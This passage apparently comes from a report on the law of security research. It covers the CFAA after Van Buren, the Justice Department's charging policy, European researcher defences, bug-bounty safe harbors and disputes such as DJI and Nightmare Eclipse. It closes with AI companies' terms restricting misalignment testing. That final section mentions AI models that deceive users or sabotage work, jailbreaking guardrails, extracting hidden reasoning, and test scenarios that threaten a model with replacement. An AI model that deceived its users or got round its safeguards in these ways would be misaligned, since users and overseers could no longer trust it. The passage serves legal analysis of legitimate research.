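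The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Van Buren on 3 June 2021 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied mainly on the word "so", which had also divided the judges in *Nosal*. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that she read "so" as referring to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer one is authorized to access. An employee who may open Folder Y on a computer but not Folder X therefore violates the act by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y, even for a forbidden purpose. Van Buren's login gave him access to the licence-plate records, so his motive was irrelevant.

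Barrett applied one test, which she called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", to both halves of the offence. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system and, once inside, either can or cannot enter a particular area of it. This fits the usual view that the first half of the offence concerns outsiders and the second concerns insiders.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought the majority had neglected the word "entitled". To be entitled to something is to have a right to it, and rights often depend on circumstances. He compared the database to land, where a person with permission to enter for one purpose can become a trespasser by entering for another. On his reading, a police officer with no police reason to search had no right to the record. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "entitled", but it could make every condition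 in every workplace policy or website's terms part of a criminal statute, the problem Wu and Kozinski had described.

#### What counts as a gate

In footnote 8 of the Van Buren opinion, Justice Barrett left open whether the test for authorized access depends only on technological limits or "also looks to limits contained in contracts or policies". That was odd, because the Court had just refused to decide Van Buren's case on the basis of a policy. The Congressional Research Service offers several possible explanations.

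The footnote could mean that a written rule counts if it closes an area entirely, but not if it only restricts the reasons for entering. An employee who plays games against a policy reserving computers for business would be safe, while an employee who opens the "games" folder after the company has banned all access to it might not be. Yet other passages in the opinion describe the offence as trespassing into computer systems, which is a poor description of opening an unlocked folder. The test could instead be mostly technical, with written rules helping to show what a barrier means. For example, if a company shares a password and lets people use it, typing it in is not trespass. The court may also have meant the footnote to leave room for earlier decisions that let a company revoke permission by letter.

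Orin Kerr, who had argued Auernheimer's appeal, had urged the Court to adopt a test based on code. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, called the decision a major victory for a narrow reading and concluded that breaking a promise online is not a crime under the act. The footnote puzzled him. His best guess was that the Court had settled that the act concerns trespass and had left lower courts to separate real barriers from mere "speed bumps". He took some comfort from footnote 9, in which Barrett linked her test to authentication, which means checking a user's credentials.

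If Kerr is right, someone who only opens a test account under a false name faces little legal risk, while someone who logs in with another person's password has plainly passed a closed gate. The serial numbers in AT&T's web addresses, which led to Auernheimer's conviction, fall between these cases, and *Van Buren* does not settle whether they count as a closed gate. The ruling also does not protect a researcher who gets past a real gate in good faith, because motive remains irrelevant under paragraph (a)(2). It does not resolve claims about intentionally damaging a computer under paragraph (a)(5)(A) either, because those do not depend on unauthorized access.

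### Later rulings in the Ninth Circuit

The Supreme Court soon returned a case between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a data company, to the Ninth Circuit. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop copying public profiles from its site. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit again held that hiQ was probably not violating the CFAA, because pages open to the whole internet have no access restriction to bypass. Later that year a district judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so LinkedIn won through contract law much of what it could not get under the CFAA.

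A newer dispute concerned what it means to "access" a computer. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on a user's behalf, and obtained a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in August 2026, finding that Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of the hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, summarised the court's reasoning as being that the person using the agent, not the company that made the agent, accesses the site. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*, welcomed this as a commonsense technical interpretation of the act. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's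 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling should reassure people who write testing tools, at least in the western states. Amazon's theory would have moved the CFAA closer to section 1201's ban on tools. But the court was only predicting who would win, and deciding who is accessing a site does not settle whether that person has permission. The user of a tool still needs an answer to the question in footnote 8.

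### The Justice Department's charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice announced its first policy directing prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy is a section of the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors.

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000* took its definition of good-faith security research from the Register of Copyrights' recommendation in the 2021 rulemaking on section 1201. The person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must meet the copyright exemption's conditions on avoiding harm and using the results to promote security. Prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the person carried out, and intended to carry out, such research.

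The borrowed definition covers more in the charging policy, which does not require researchers to have acquired the device lawfully or to have the operator's permission. It could therefore cover an outsider who tests a company's live website without asking, the kind of work the copyright exemption helps least.

The definition excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owner, even if they call it research. This clearly rules out someone who threatens to publish unless a company pays, but the policy does not discuss someone who reports a flaw and asks whether there is a reward. The word "solely" also makes it unclear whether the definition covers people with several motives, such as a consultant who hopes a published finding will attract clients. Prosecutors can consult the department's computer-crime section about such cases.

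#### Terms of service and letters

The policy also narrows charges against people who are not doing security research. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must generally show that code or configuration divided the computer into areas, and that the defendant entered one they knew was closed to them. Prosecutors may not rely on a breach of the terms of a website open to the public. Its examples of such breaches include embellished dating profiles, pseudonyms on social networks, and fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. The last example matches the research in *Sandvig* almost exactly.

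Here the department mostly adopted the technical answer to the question in footnote 8, with exceptions. A contract can still matter if it bars someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances. Even a weak technical barrier can count, because it can still show that visitors aren't allowed in. Someone who is allowed to use only their own account on a website and opens another person's can face charges. Testers often do this to show that a site fails to keep its customers' data separate, so they would have to rely on the good-faith provision.

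The Justice Department will not argue that breaking a company's terms of service automatically ends a person's permission to access its systems. But if the company sends a clear cease-and-desist letter and the person understands it, the department treats later access as unauthorized. A researcher who continues after such a letter can no longer simply argue that they had permission, though good-faith research remains a reason for the department to decline the case.

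#### Limits and current status

Researchers cannot enforce the policy. It is "intended solely for the guidance of attorneys for the government", and a defendant cannot ask a judge to dismiss charges because a prosecutor ignored it. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging, and they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring an exceeds-authorized-access charge against that section's advice. These internal checks should make a careless prosecution less likely.

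Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* questioned how much the revision changed the department's practice and pointed out that it does not affect civil CFAA claims, so private companies can still sue. State prosecutors can still charge people under their own computer-crime laws. The department can also rewrite the policy without approval from Congress or a court.

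The Justice Manual still carried the 2022 text in May 2026. Four years without a change suggest that the policy has become settled practice, but do not guarantee that it will remain in place. In *Sandvig*, the government relied on earlier, non-binding charging guidance, and Bates refused to treat it as removing the threat of prosecution.

### Defences written into statute abroad

A statutory defence is more secure, because the defendant can plead it in court and only the legislature can remove it. Belgium introduced one in February 2023. It protects people who investigate, without the owner's consent, flaws in systems located in Belgium, provided they do not intend to defraud or do harm and go no further than they need to prove the flaw. They must report the flaw to the organisation responsible and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency. They need a written agreement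 before investigating the systems of some sensitive bodies, including intelligence services and courts.

Belgium re-enacted the scheme in 2024 in the law that carries out NIS2, the European Union's directive on network security. The new version requires a short report within 24 hours of finding the flaw and a full one within 72 hours. Researchers may not publish without the agency's agreement, a power over publication that American companies have repeatedly tried to obtain through lawsuits. A public agency has less reason than a vendor to hide an embarrassing flaw, but a researcher who publishes without its agreement loses the defence.

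Portugal added a similar provision to its cybercrime law in December 2025, through a decree that was part of its NIS2 legislation and was due to take effect 120 days later. To qualify, researchers must be trying to find flaws they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek a financial benefit beyond normal pay for their work. They must promptly tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, keep any data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the fix. The law also rules out certain methods, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, stealing passwords and installing malicious software. For someone planning a test, such a list is more useful than a general duty to avoid harm, but attackers can still use methods that researchers cannot try without legal risk.

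Germany has come close to adopting a legal defence for security researchers. In November 2024 its justice ministry published a draft bill under which access would not count as unauthorised if a person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and the access was necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, before parliament could pass the bill. The next coalition promised in its 2025 agreement to give security researchers legal certainty, but had not enacted a law to do so by the end of that year.

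The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, and has no defence for good-faith research. Members of the House of Lords proposed one during debates on a data bill in 2024 and 2025, but ministers rejected it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. His statement marked a change of position but gave researchers no legal protection from prosecution.

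### Three European disputes

A German contractor's case shows why the ministry's draft mattered. In 2021 a client asked him to find out why software from Modern Solution, a company that connected retailers to online marketplaces, was filling a database with log messages. He found that the program contained a readable password for Modern Solution's own server. He used it and saw that the server held data on about 700,000 shoppers. He reported the problem, and a blogger made it public. Modern Solution complained to the police, who searched his home and took his equipment.

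A local court in Jülich at first refused to hear the case because it considered the password too poorly protected to secure the data. A higher court in Aachen disagreed and sent the case back. In January 2024 the Jülich court fined him €3,000 for obtaining data protected against unauthorised access. The Aachen court rejected his appeal that November, and the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected a further appeal in 2025. Under the statute, it mattered only that he had got past a password, not why he had done so or how badly the company had hidden it. An American judge applying *Van Buren* might well also find that he lacked authorisation to access the data, but a federal prosecutor in the United States would have instructions to consider his good faith.

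In Malta, four computer science students found in 2022 that FreeHour, a timetable-sharing app for students, was exposing its users' data. They e-mailed the company, gave it three months to fix the flaw before they would publish, and asked whether they might receive a reward. Police arrested them that November and seized their computers. Prosecutors later pursued charges against some of the students and a university lecturer who had advised them. The case ended in 2025 with presidential pardons, which gave no defence to students who might do the same in future. The request for a reward could also have caused trouble under Portugal's law, which would have required them to show that they were not seeking a financial benefit.

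The Polish dispute began in 2022, when an independent workshop could not get several Newag trains to start after servicing them. It hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who extracted and studied the trains' software. They concluded that it contained code that would disable a train under certain conditions, including a long stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied adding the code. After the researchers presented their findings in December 2023, Newag sued them and the workshop for copyright infringement and unfair competition, among other claims. The suits were still in progress in 2025.

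Since 2017, Poland's criminal code has protected people from punishment for certain computer offences if they act solely to secure a system, promptly notify whoever runs it and cause no damage. This defence could not defeat Newag's civil claims, and the researchers had in any case been working for a customer with access to the trains. The Belgian and Portuguese provisions also deal mainly with unauthorised access, so a manufacturer in those countries could still bring claims under copyright and competition law.

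## Company promises not to sue researchers, 2000 to 2026

Without waiting for Congress or a court, a company can protect researchers by permitting outsiders to test its systems and promising not to sue them. This removes most of the legal risk that the company controls. Few companies did this before 2010. Many now publish such promises, but the protection depends on the wording, and a company can attach conditions or withdraw its promise.

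### From reporting rules to paid bounties

In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, rules for reporting software flaws. Researchers who followed it would e-mail the software's maker, allow five working days for a reply, and publish if none came. The rules made researchers more predictable but did not bind companies, which could still sue someone who had followed them exactly.

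Companies made their first promises cautiously. In 2008 Microsoft said it would not sue or press charges against people who responsibly reported flaws in its online services. Facebook made a similar promise in 2010 to people who gave it a reasonable time to respond and tried in good faith to avoid violating privacy or disrupting the site. Also in 2010, Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did not report privately was irresponsible, with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Under this practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the details become public once customers can install the fix.

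Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, developed separately. Netscape offered one in 1995, Mozilla in 2004, Google in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded around 2012, run bounty programs for other organisations. A company with a bounty pays only for flaws that people find, hears about them early, and usually gains some say over publication.

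But a company could offer to pay researchers without promising not to sue them. Early terms often required researchers to obey all applicable laws, which was little help to someone whose testing might be illegal without permission. They seldom mentioned the CFAA or section 1201, and the company's ordinary terms of service might still forbid reverse engineering. SDMI had written similar rules for its 2000 contest, permitting the attacks but reserving its DMCA rights over everything else.

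### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

The Chinese drone maker DJI launched a bug bounty in August 2017, with rewards of $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). Hobbyists were already removing the limits DJI had built into its drones, and the American and Australian militaries had grounded its equipment over security concerns. DJI announced the program in a one-page press release without rules on what people could test, and did not publish rules until 16 November.

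Kevin Finisterre, a researcher who had suggested a bounty to DJI, found that the company had left the private key for its website's encryption certificate on the code-sharing site GitHub. DJI had also exposed a key to its Amazon storage, which let him see unencrypted flight logs, passports and driving licences. Some of the logs came from accounts with government and military addresses. According to CyberScoop's *How DJI fumbled its bug bounty program and created a PR nightmare*, a DJI representative had approved this kind of testing in an e-mail. Finisterre sent his report in late September, and DJI agreed to pay him $30,000.

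Nearly a month later DJI sent Finisterre a contract that he had to sign before it would pay him. The first version required him to stop making "untrue or misleading statements" about DJI. The Next Web (2017) reported that it would also have barred him from exploiting any security flaws he found. Researchers often have to exploit a flaw to confirm it. Finisterre worked for Department 13, which makes equipment for tracking and jamming drones, and he thought the wording threatened his right to work as well as his freedom of speech.

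Brendan Schulman, who negotiated for DJI in the United States, got some of the wording softened. SecurityWeek reported that during those talks, DJI's legal department in China sent Finisterre a letter warning that he might face charges under the CFAA. The unsigned letter accused him of hacking into a system outside the bounty program. DroneDJ's *Security researcher exposes DJI customer data, walks away from $30k bug bounty* reports that four lawyers advised him that the agreement was risky and that DJI had probably written it in bad faith to silence anyone who signed. He gave up the money and on 16 November published an 18-page account of the dispute, including his correspondence with DJI employees.

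DJI responded by calling him "a hacker". In a longer statement later that month, DJI (2017) denied threatening him or requiring his silence. It described the letter as an unsigned draft and said he had not complained about it and had kept negotiating for two weeks. Its last version of the contract would have let him publish after 90 days, and he had agreed to that in principle. DJI also said it had fixed the storage problem within a day of his report and had paid almost a dozen other researchers.

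If DJI described its last offer accurately, the terms on publication were reasonable, since many researchers accept a 90-day delay. But Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017) reports that the "final offer" still gave the researcher no protection against legal action, and DJI's statement did not dispute this. He would have accepted limits on his speech, and DJI could still have brought the lawsuit whose possibility it had just raised. The e-mail approving his tests would have been his best defence, but DJI could have argued that the sender had no power to approve them, or had not meant to let him look through customers' documents.

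The rules DJI published on 16 November were in some ways worse. Murison (2017), in *Inside DJI's Flawed Bug Bounty Program*, quoted a clause giving DJI "sole discretion" over when and how to disclose a reported flaw. Another clause required researchers to cover DJI's losses and legal fees from claims connected with their reports. PayPal's bounty had similar language, so DJI did not invent the practice of shifting legal risk onto researchers.

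### What a safe-harbor clause does

The legal scholar Elazari opened her 2018 talk, *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, with DJI's dispute. She had been urging companies to put legal protection into their bounty terms, and by then some had begun to do so. In March 2018 the file-storage company Dropbox published a new disclosure policy and invited others to copy it. That August, Elazari and Bugcrowd launched disclose.io, which offers standard terms that any organisation can adopt. HackerOne followed in 2022 with its Gold Standard, a short uniform clause, so that researchers would not have to interpret a different promise for every program.

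The disclose.io clause states that research done under the policy is authorized under anti-hacking laws. Dropbox's policy did the same and named the CFAA. Such authorization is stronger than a promise not to sue, which binds only the company that makes it. A prosecutor charging a researcher under paragraph (a)(2) would have to overcome the owner's published permission. The authorization also avoids much of the uncertainty that *Van Buren* left about written rules, because the written policy grants access.

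The company next promises not to start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy. Suppose a researcher has permission to test a company's online shop and follows a link to its payroll server, which the policy excludes. The company has not authorized that access, so a prosecutor could still in theory charge her, but the company has agreed not to sue. Its promise not to "support" legal action should also prevent it from volunteering help in someone else's case, though it would still have to obey a court order for its records. HackerOne's clause adds a promise not to report the researcher.

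The part on section 1201 also combines permission with a promise not to sue. A company that owns the software can authorize researchers to bypass its locks, so they do not violate the section. Dropbox also waived any DMCA claim for bypassing the protections on applications covered by its policy. A waiver alone would not stop a supplier from suing over its own code inside the product. A promise about circumvention also does not clearly cover the separate ban on distributing tools, so a researcher who wants to publish a program that breaks the lock should ask the company first.

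Disclose.io and HackerOne also have the company waive any terms of service that conflict with the research. Without this waiver, a researcher could have permission under the disclosure policy and still breach the contract she accepted when she opened her account. The company might then sue for breach, or argue that the contract takes precedence over the policy. Even with the waiver, the company may still be able to close her account, because many contracts allow it to do so for any reason.

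Finally, if someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company promises to make it known that she complied with the policy. This could matter a great deal if a prosecutor has charged her with unauthorized access, since the system's owner would be confirming that she had permission. But the company does not agree to pay for her lawyer or any damages, and the other party can still sue.

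Dropbox and disclose.io protect people who follow the company's policy. HackerOne protects "good faith security research", using nearly the same definition as the Justice Department's charging policy. A researcher who breaks a minor program rule may therefore still qualify under HackerOne's clause. But she has to meet a fairly general test about avoiding harm and promoting security, and a company might interpret that test differently after an embarrassing discovery.

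Courts have rarely had to decide how binding these clauses are. A researcher who relied on one could argue that it formed a contract, or that it would be unfair to let the company break its promise. The clauses are still useful before any dispute begins, because a cautious university lawyer can see that the company has agreed to the work.

### The US government's version

The Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in April and May 2016, with HackerOne managing it. About 1,400 people registered to test a handful of public military websites, and they found 138 valid, previously unreported flaws. The department spent about $150,000, roughly half of it on rewards. The program gave permission only to registered participants who met its eligibility rules, and only for a few weeks. That November, the department published a standing disclosure policy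 that allowed anyone to test its public websites but offered no payment.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required civilian agencies to make a similar promise in September 2020, in Binding Operational Directive 20-01. Each agency had to publish a disclosure policy within 180 days. The policy had to cover at least one internet-connected system at first and all such systems within two years. It also had to list the permitted kinds of testing, treat good-faith efforts to follow the policy as authorized, and commit the agency not to recommend or pursue legal action over them. The directive did not apply to national security systems or require agencies to pay for reports.

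CISA also prohibited some of the terms that private companies had used. Agencies could not require researchers to identify themselves, restrict testing to registered people or American citizens, or stop researchers from publishing. They could only ask for a reasonable, limited time to respond before publication. Finisterre would have avoided most of his dispute with DJI under such a policy, because he would have had written permission before he began and would not have needed consent to publish.

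An agency does not control federal prosecutors, so the Justice Department can still bring charges after the agency commits not to pursue legal action. The agency's authorization protects researchers more, because prosecutors would have to argue that a person accessed a government computer without permission when the agency responsible for it had publicly given permission.

### Where the promises stop

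Threats have continued alongside these policies. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by disclose.io, listed 75 incidents by July 2026. In one 2021 incident, a conference cancelled a talk on Xerox printers by Raphaël Rigo of Airbus an hour before he was due to speak, citing "pending legal action". He gave the talk that April. The archive relies on submitted cases, so it cannot show whether threats are becoming rarer.

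The first limit on a company's promise is its scope. Policies often exclude tests that could overload a server, attempts to trick employees, and certain products or systems. Some exclusions are sensible, since a careless test could interrupt a service people depend on. But a company can also exclude the system it is most worried about, and attackers will ignore the exclusion. David Kovar, a researcher quoted by Murison, complained that DJI alone could decide whether someone had "attacked" its infrastructure, even if the program covered the system involved. Scope also depends on the kind of flaw, which is one reason separate safe harbors for AI research later appeared.

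Conditions on publication can undo much of the protection a policy gives researchers. Apple's bounty rules allow researchers to copy, decompile and modify its software, but only if they share the results with Apple. Corellium, which makes virtual iPhones, said in court that Apple had approved it for an earlier, invitation-only version of the bounty and then failed to pay for flaws it reported. Apple sued Corellium anyway, over its product. Dropbox was more generous. It asked researchers to give it a reasonable time to fix a flaw, but accepted that it should not be able to delay publication forever.

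A company can also withdraw its promise. In 2020 researchers at MIT identified flaws in Voatz, a mobile voting app used in several American elections. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) reports that Voatz denied the findings and removed legal protections for independent researchers. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its platform. A withdrawal should not make earlier, authorized access illegal, and HackerOne's clause covers whatever researchers did while the program was active. But a researcher halfway through a project may have to stop, and a dated copy of the policy would be useful if the company later disputes its terms.

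A company cannot give permission to test property it does not control. Iowa's court system hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings, and in September 2019 two of the firm's employees were inside a county courthouse when the sheriff had them arrested for burglary. The state had authorized the test, but the county owned the building. Prosecutors dropped the charges about four months later. Control of online services is often divided too, since one company may run a website on another's servers using software from a third. HackerOne's clause includes a warning that it does not bind any of those other parties.

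DJI could have permitted Finisterre to enter its storage, but it could not have waived its customers' legal rights over personal data such as their passports. Dropbox therefore included instructions in its policy for researchers who came across someone else's data. A researcher who stops at the first few files and deletes them is much easier to defend than one who downloads everything to show how serious the flaw is.

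### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

On 2 April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, along with code to exploit it. By late May the researcher had published five more Windows flaws before Microsoft had fixes. Most let an attacker who already had some access to a computer gain greater control. One, YellowKey, let someone with a stolen laptop get past its disk encryption. Attackers soon used at least three of the six.

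In *A shared responsibility*, a post of 27 May 2026, Microsoft objected that the researcher had not shared the details before publication. It called releasing exploit code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable", because this gives criminals a working method while customers wait for an update. The attacks support this objection, and people can often prove that a flaw exists without publishing code that anyone can run.

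Nightmare Eclipse blamed Microsoft for the breakdown, alleging that it had deleted the account used to report flaws, withheld bounties and removed a credit from an advisory. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company does not remove such accounts and could not tell which one the researcher meant, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. Microsoft did close the researcher's account on GitHub, which it owns.

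#### The reference to criminal cases

The legal dispute arose from two sentences near the end of the post, in which Microsoft described how its staff track people who attack its customers and said that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against "these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers concluded that "those that enable" included the person who had published the code, because Microsoft had just listed the six flaws and complained that publishing the code had put it in the hands of "bad actors". Read more narrowly, the phrase referred only to the attackers' accomplices.

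Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, asked whether publishing such code was "'criminal activity' now", as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*. Katie Moussouris, who had helped Microsoft drop the phrase "responsible disclosure" in 2010, objected to its return and to the mention of the crimes unit, and predicted that researchers would stop trusting the company. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*, Florian Roth of Nextron Systems acknowledged that Nightmare Eclipse might have been unreasonable but thought Microsoft had badly misjudged its response. The Stack reported that some researchers gave Nightmare Eclipse flaws of their own to publish.

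On 1 June Microsoft said on social media that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research". It said it would work with law enforcement when someone "breaks the law and engages in malicious activity causing real harm". It also admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short". It did not repeat the phrase "responsible disclosure".

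The clarification covered publication as well as research, and it did not exclude people who publish before a patch. Its second sentence requires both a crime and malicious, harmful conduct, which is much narrower than "those that enable". But Microsoft only stated an intention. It did not authorize research or waive claims, and it kept the power to decide who was malicious. A clause like Dropbox's would be more useful to a researcher who needed a lawyer's approval.

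Prosecutors would probably have struggled to bring a case over the code alone. Disclose.io's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026), stated that no researcher had faced CFAA charges solely for publishing exploit code. McDanel's prosecution for e-mailing customers about a flaw was close to such a case, but the government asked the court to reverse his conviction. Someone who studies Windows on their own computer does not need to access Microsoft's systems. To treat publication as helping attackers commit a crime, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the researcher intended to help them, not just that attackers found the code useful.

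The case is less reassuring for Nightmare Eclipse than for other researchers because of his motives. In September 2026 he came forward as Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked for Microsoft's security response team in Germany. By his account, Microsoft dismissed him after accusing him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders, never explained the accusation, and won most of the resulting case in a Cologne labour court. Burnel (2026) reports in *Windows Zero-Days* that he described the releases as a protest against his dismissal. Burnel counted ten in five months, almost all within hours of Microsoft's monthly security updates, which would leave customers waiting longest for the next regular fix. The protest and its timing would make it hard for him to claim that he was acting "primarily to promote" security, as the Justice Department's policy requires.

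Most safe harbors would not have covered Naceri either, because they expect researchers to give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. In June, he suggested that Microsoft had taken legal action against him over the disclosures, but nobody has confirmed it. He was still publishing in November, when *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) reported another unpatched flaw that gives an attacker full control of a Windows computer.

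## AI companies' terms of service and the call for a safe harbor, 2023 to 2026

Most companies' promises to researchers cover security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. An AI model that lies to its users or sabotages the work they give it, behaviour researchers call misalignment, may have no such flaw. Developers of the leading commercial models usually do not release the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Outsiders who want to test these models for misalignment therefore usually have to use the developer's own service, under a contract that applies to every query they send.

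In March 2024 a group of researchers asked AI developers to promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, extended its legal protection to some safety research in response. But in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, still prohibited several common testing methods unless the researcher had permission.

### What the terms prohibit

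A researcher who wants to know whether a model will act against its user's instructions might give it a fictional office job, leave it an e-mail about its employer's plan to replace it, and run the scenario hundreds of times with small changes. She can do this with ordinary prompts. Other experiments require her to get past the model's refusals, read reasoning that the AI company hides, or train a second model on the first one's answers, and the companies' terms of service restrict all three.

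#### Bypassing safeguards

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from intentionally bypassing its products' guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". One of its examples is jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect eight days later, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual customers, also prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations".

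Researchers can often study misalignment without a jailbreak, but they may need one to find out whether a model can do a dangerous task that it refuses. Anthropic's policy protects ordinary security research if people use Claude to test systems they own or have permission to test, but the clause on bypassing Claude's own guardrails has no such exception.

OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", a phrase its policy does not define. The ban may be aimed at customers who use OpenAI's tools to test other people's systems, but the wording also covers outsiders who test OpenAI's models without an invitation. Elsewhere, the policy lets customers use the models for research, evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries". This permission appears in a passage about training rival models, so the boundaries are probably the limits on training. A researcher could argue that the permission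 covers safety tests because they are evaluations. OpenAI could reply that a specific ban overrides a general permission. The company may also grant exceptions to approved partners, though its only example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, and those clauses often mentioned breaching guardrails. Anthropic's terms were the most detailed. Google's were harder to follow because they were split among a general policy on generative AI, terms for the Gemini API, and broader terms for all its APIs. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit studies of how easily users can get past guardrails, whether or not the researchers were red-teaming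 (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

That conclusion may be a little too strong for Google. In its December 2024 policy, Google prohibited circumventing safety filters but said it might make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons. A researcher would still rely on Google to agree that her work qualified.

The comparison left out Meta, whose Llama models were easier to test in one respect. People could download them and test them on their own computers, without an account that Meta could close. Under Llama 2's licence, however, a user could still lose the right to the model by using its outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

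#### Hidden reasoning and reverse engineering

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide it or show only a summary. Misalignment researchers want to read the full version because it may reveal a motive that is hidden in the answer. OpenAI prohibits attempts to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. Its consumer terms more broadly prohibit attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models.

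Reading a summary that OpenAI displays doesn't break these rules, but tricking the model into repeating its hidden reasoning probably does. It is less clear whether a researcher may simply ask the model to explain an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Anthropic now tries to detect attempts to collect reasoning in this way. A researcher investigating why Claude had deceived a user might send similar prompts, and an automated system could mistake the researcher for a competitor.

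#### Automated testing

A model may misbehave in only a few runs out of a thousand, so researchers need software to send their prompts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit bots and scripts unless the customer uses an API key or has Anthropic's explicit permission. OpenAI prohibits automated extraction of outputs from its consumer services.

For most experiments, then, a researcher can comply by paying for the programming interface. This helps less if she wants to study the consumer app, which may give the model different instructions and tools. She may have to type prompts into the app by hand, which would limit her to finding fairly common misbehaviour.

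#### Training on outputs

Anthropic requires prior authorization for using Claude's outputs to train any AI model, even one that does not compete with Claude. A researcher who collected Claude's deceptive answers to train a small program to recognise similar ones would need permission, even if she planned to give the program away as a safety tool.

OpenAI's rule is narrower. It covers models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, so it presumably does not cover a lie detector. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 expressly allowed customers to train classifiers on outputs if they did not distribute the classifiers (OpenAI, 2023), and the current policy allows exceptions in a customer's own contract. The current ban also applies to people who supply outputs from an evaluation to train a rival model. A researcher who publishes transcripts so that others can check her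 work has a different purpose, although she cannot stop a rival from training on them.

#### Less obvious clauses

Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Some misalignment experiments put a model under pressure, for example by threatening hundreds of times to delete it. A researcher with a good experimental reason could argue that the treatment was not needless, but Anthropic would decide whether it was.

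Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover an accurate report that Claude lies. Anthropic would attract a good deal of criticism if it enforced the clause that way, and a court might well reject that reading, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

Anthropic's terms let customers refuse to have models trained on their conversations, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Misalignment tests are likely to be flagged. If Anthropic trains a later model on such a test, that model might pass it because it has learned the scenario, and the researcher would have to write a new one.

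OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. A researcher who gives an agent real e-mail or payment tools to see whether it misuses them therefore accepts responsibility for the result, and would be wise to use simulated tools instead.

### Suspension and damages

OpenAI's terms for individuals let it suspend an account if it determines that the customer broke its rules or that their use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Anthropic's usage policy sets a lower threshold, letting it slow, limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. Both companies let customers appeal.

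Anthropic also prohibits banned users from opening a new account or using someone else's. A colleague who lends a banned researcher her account breaks the rules too, so one ban can cause trouble for a whole laboratory.

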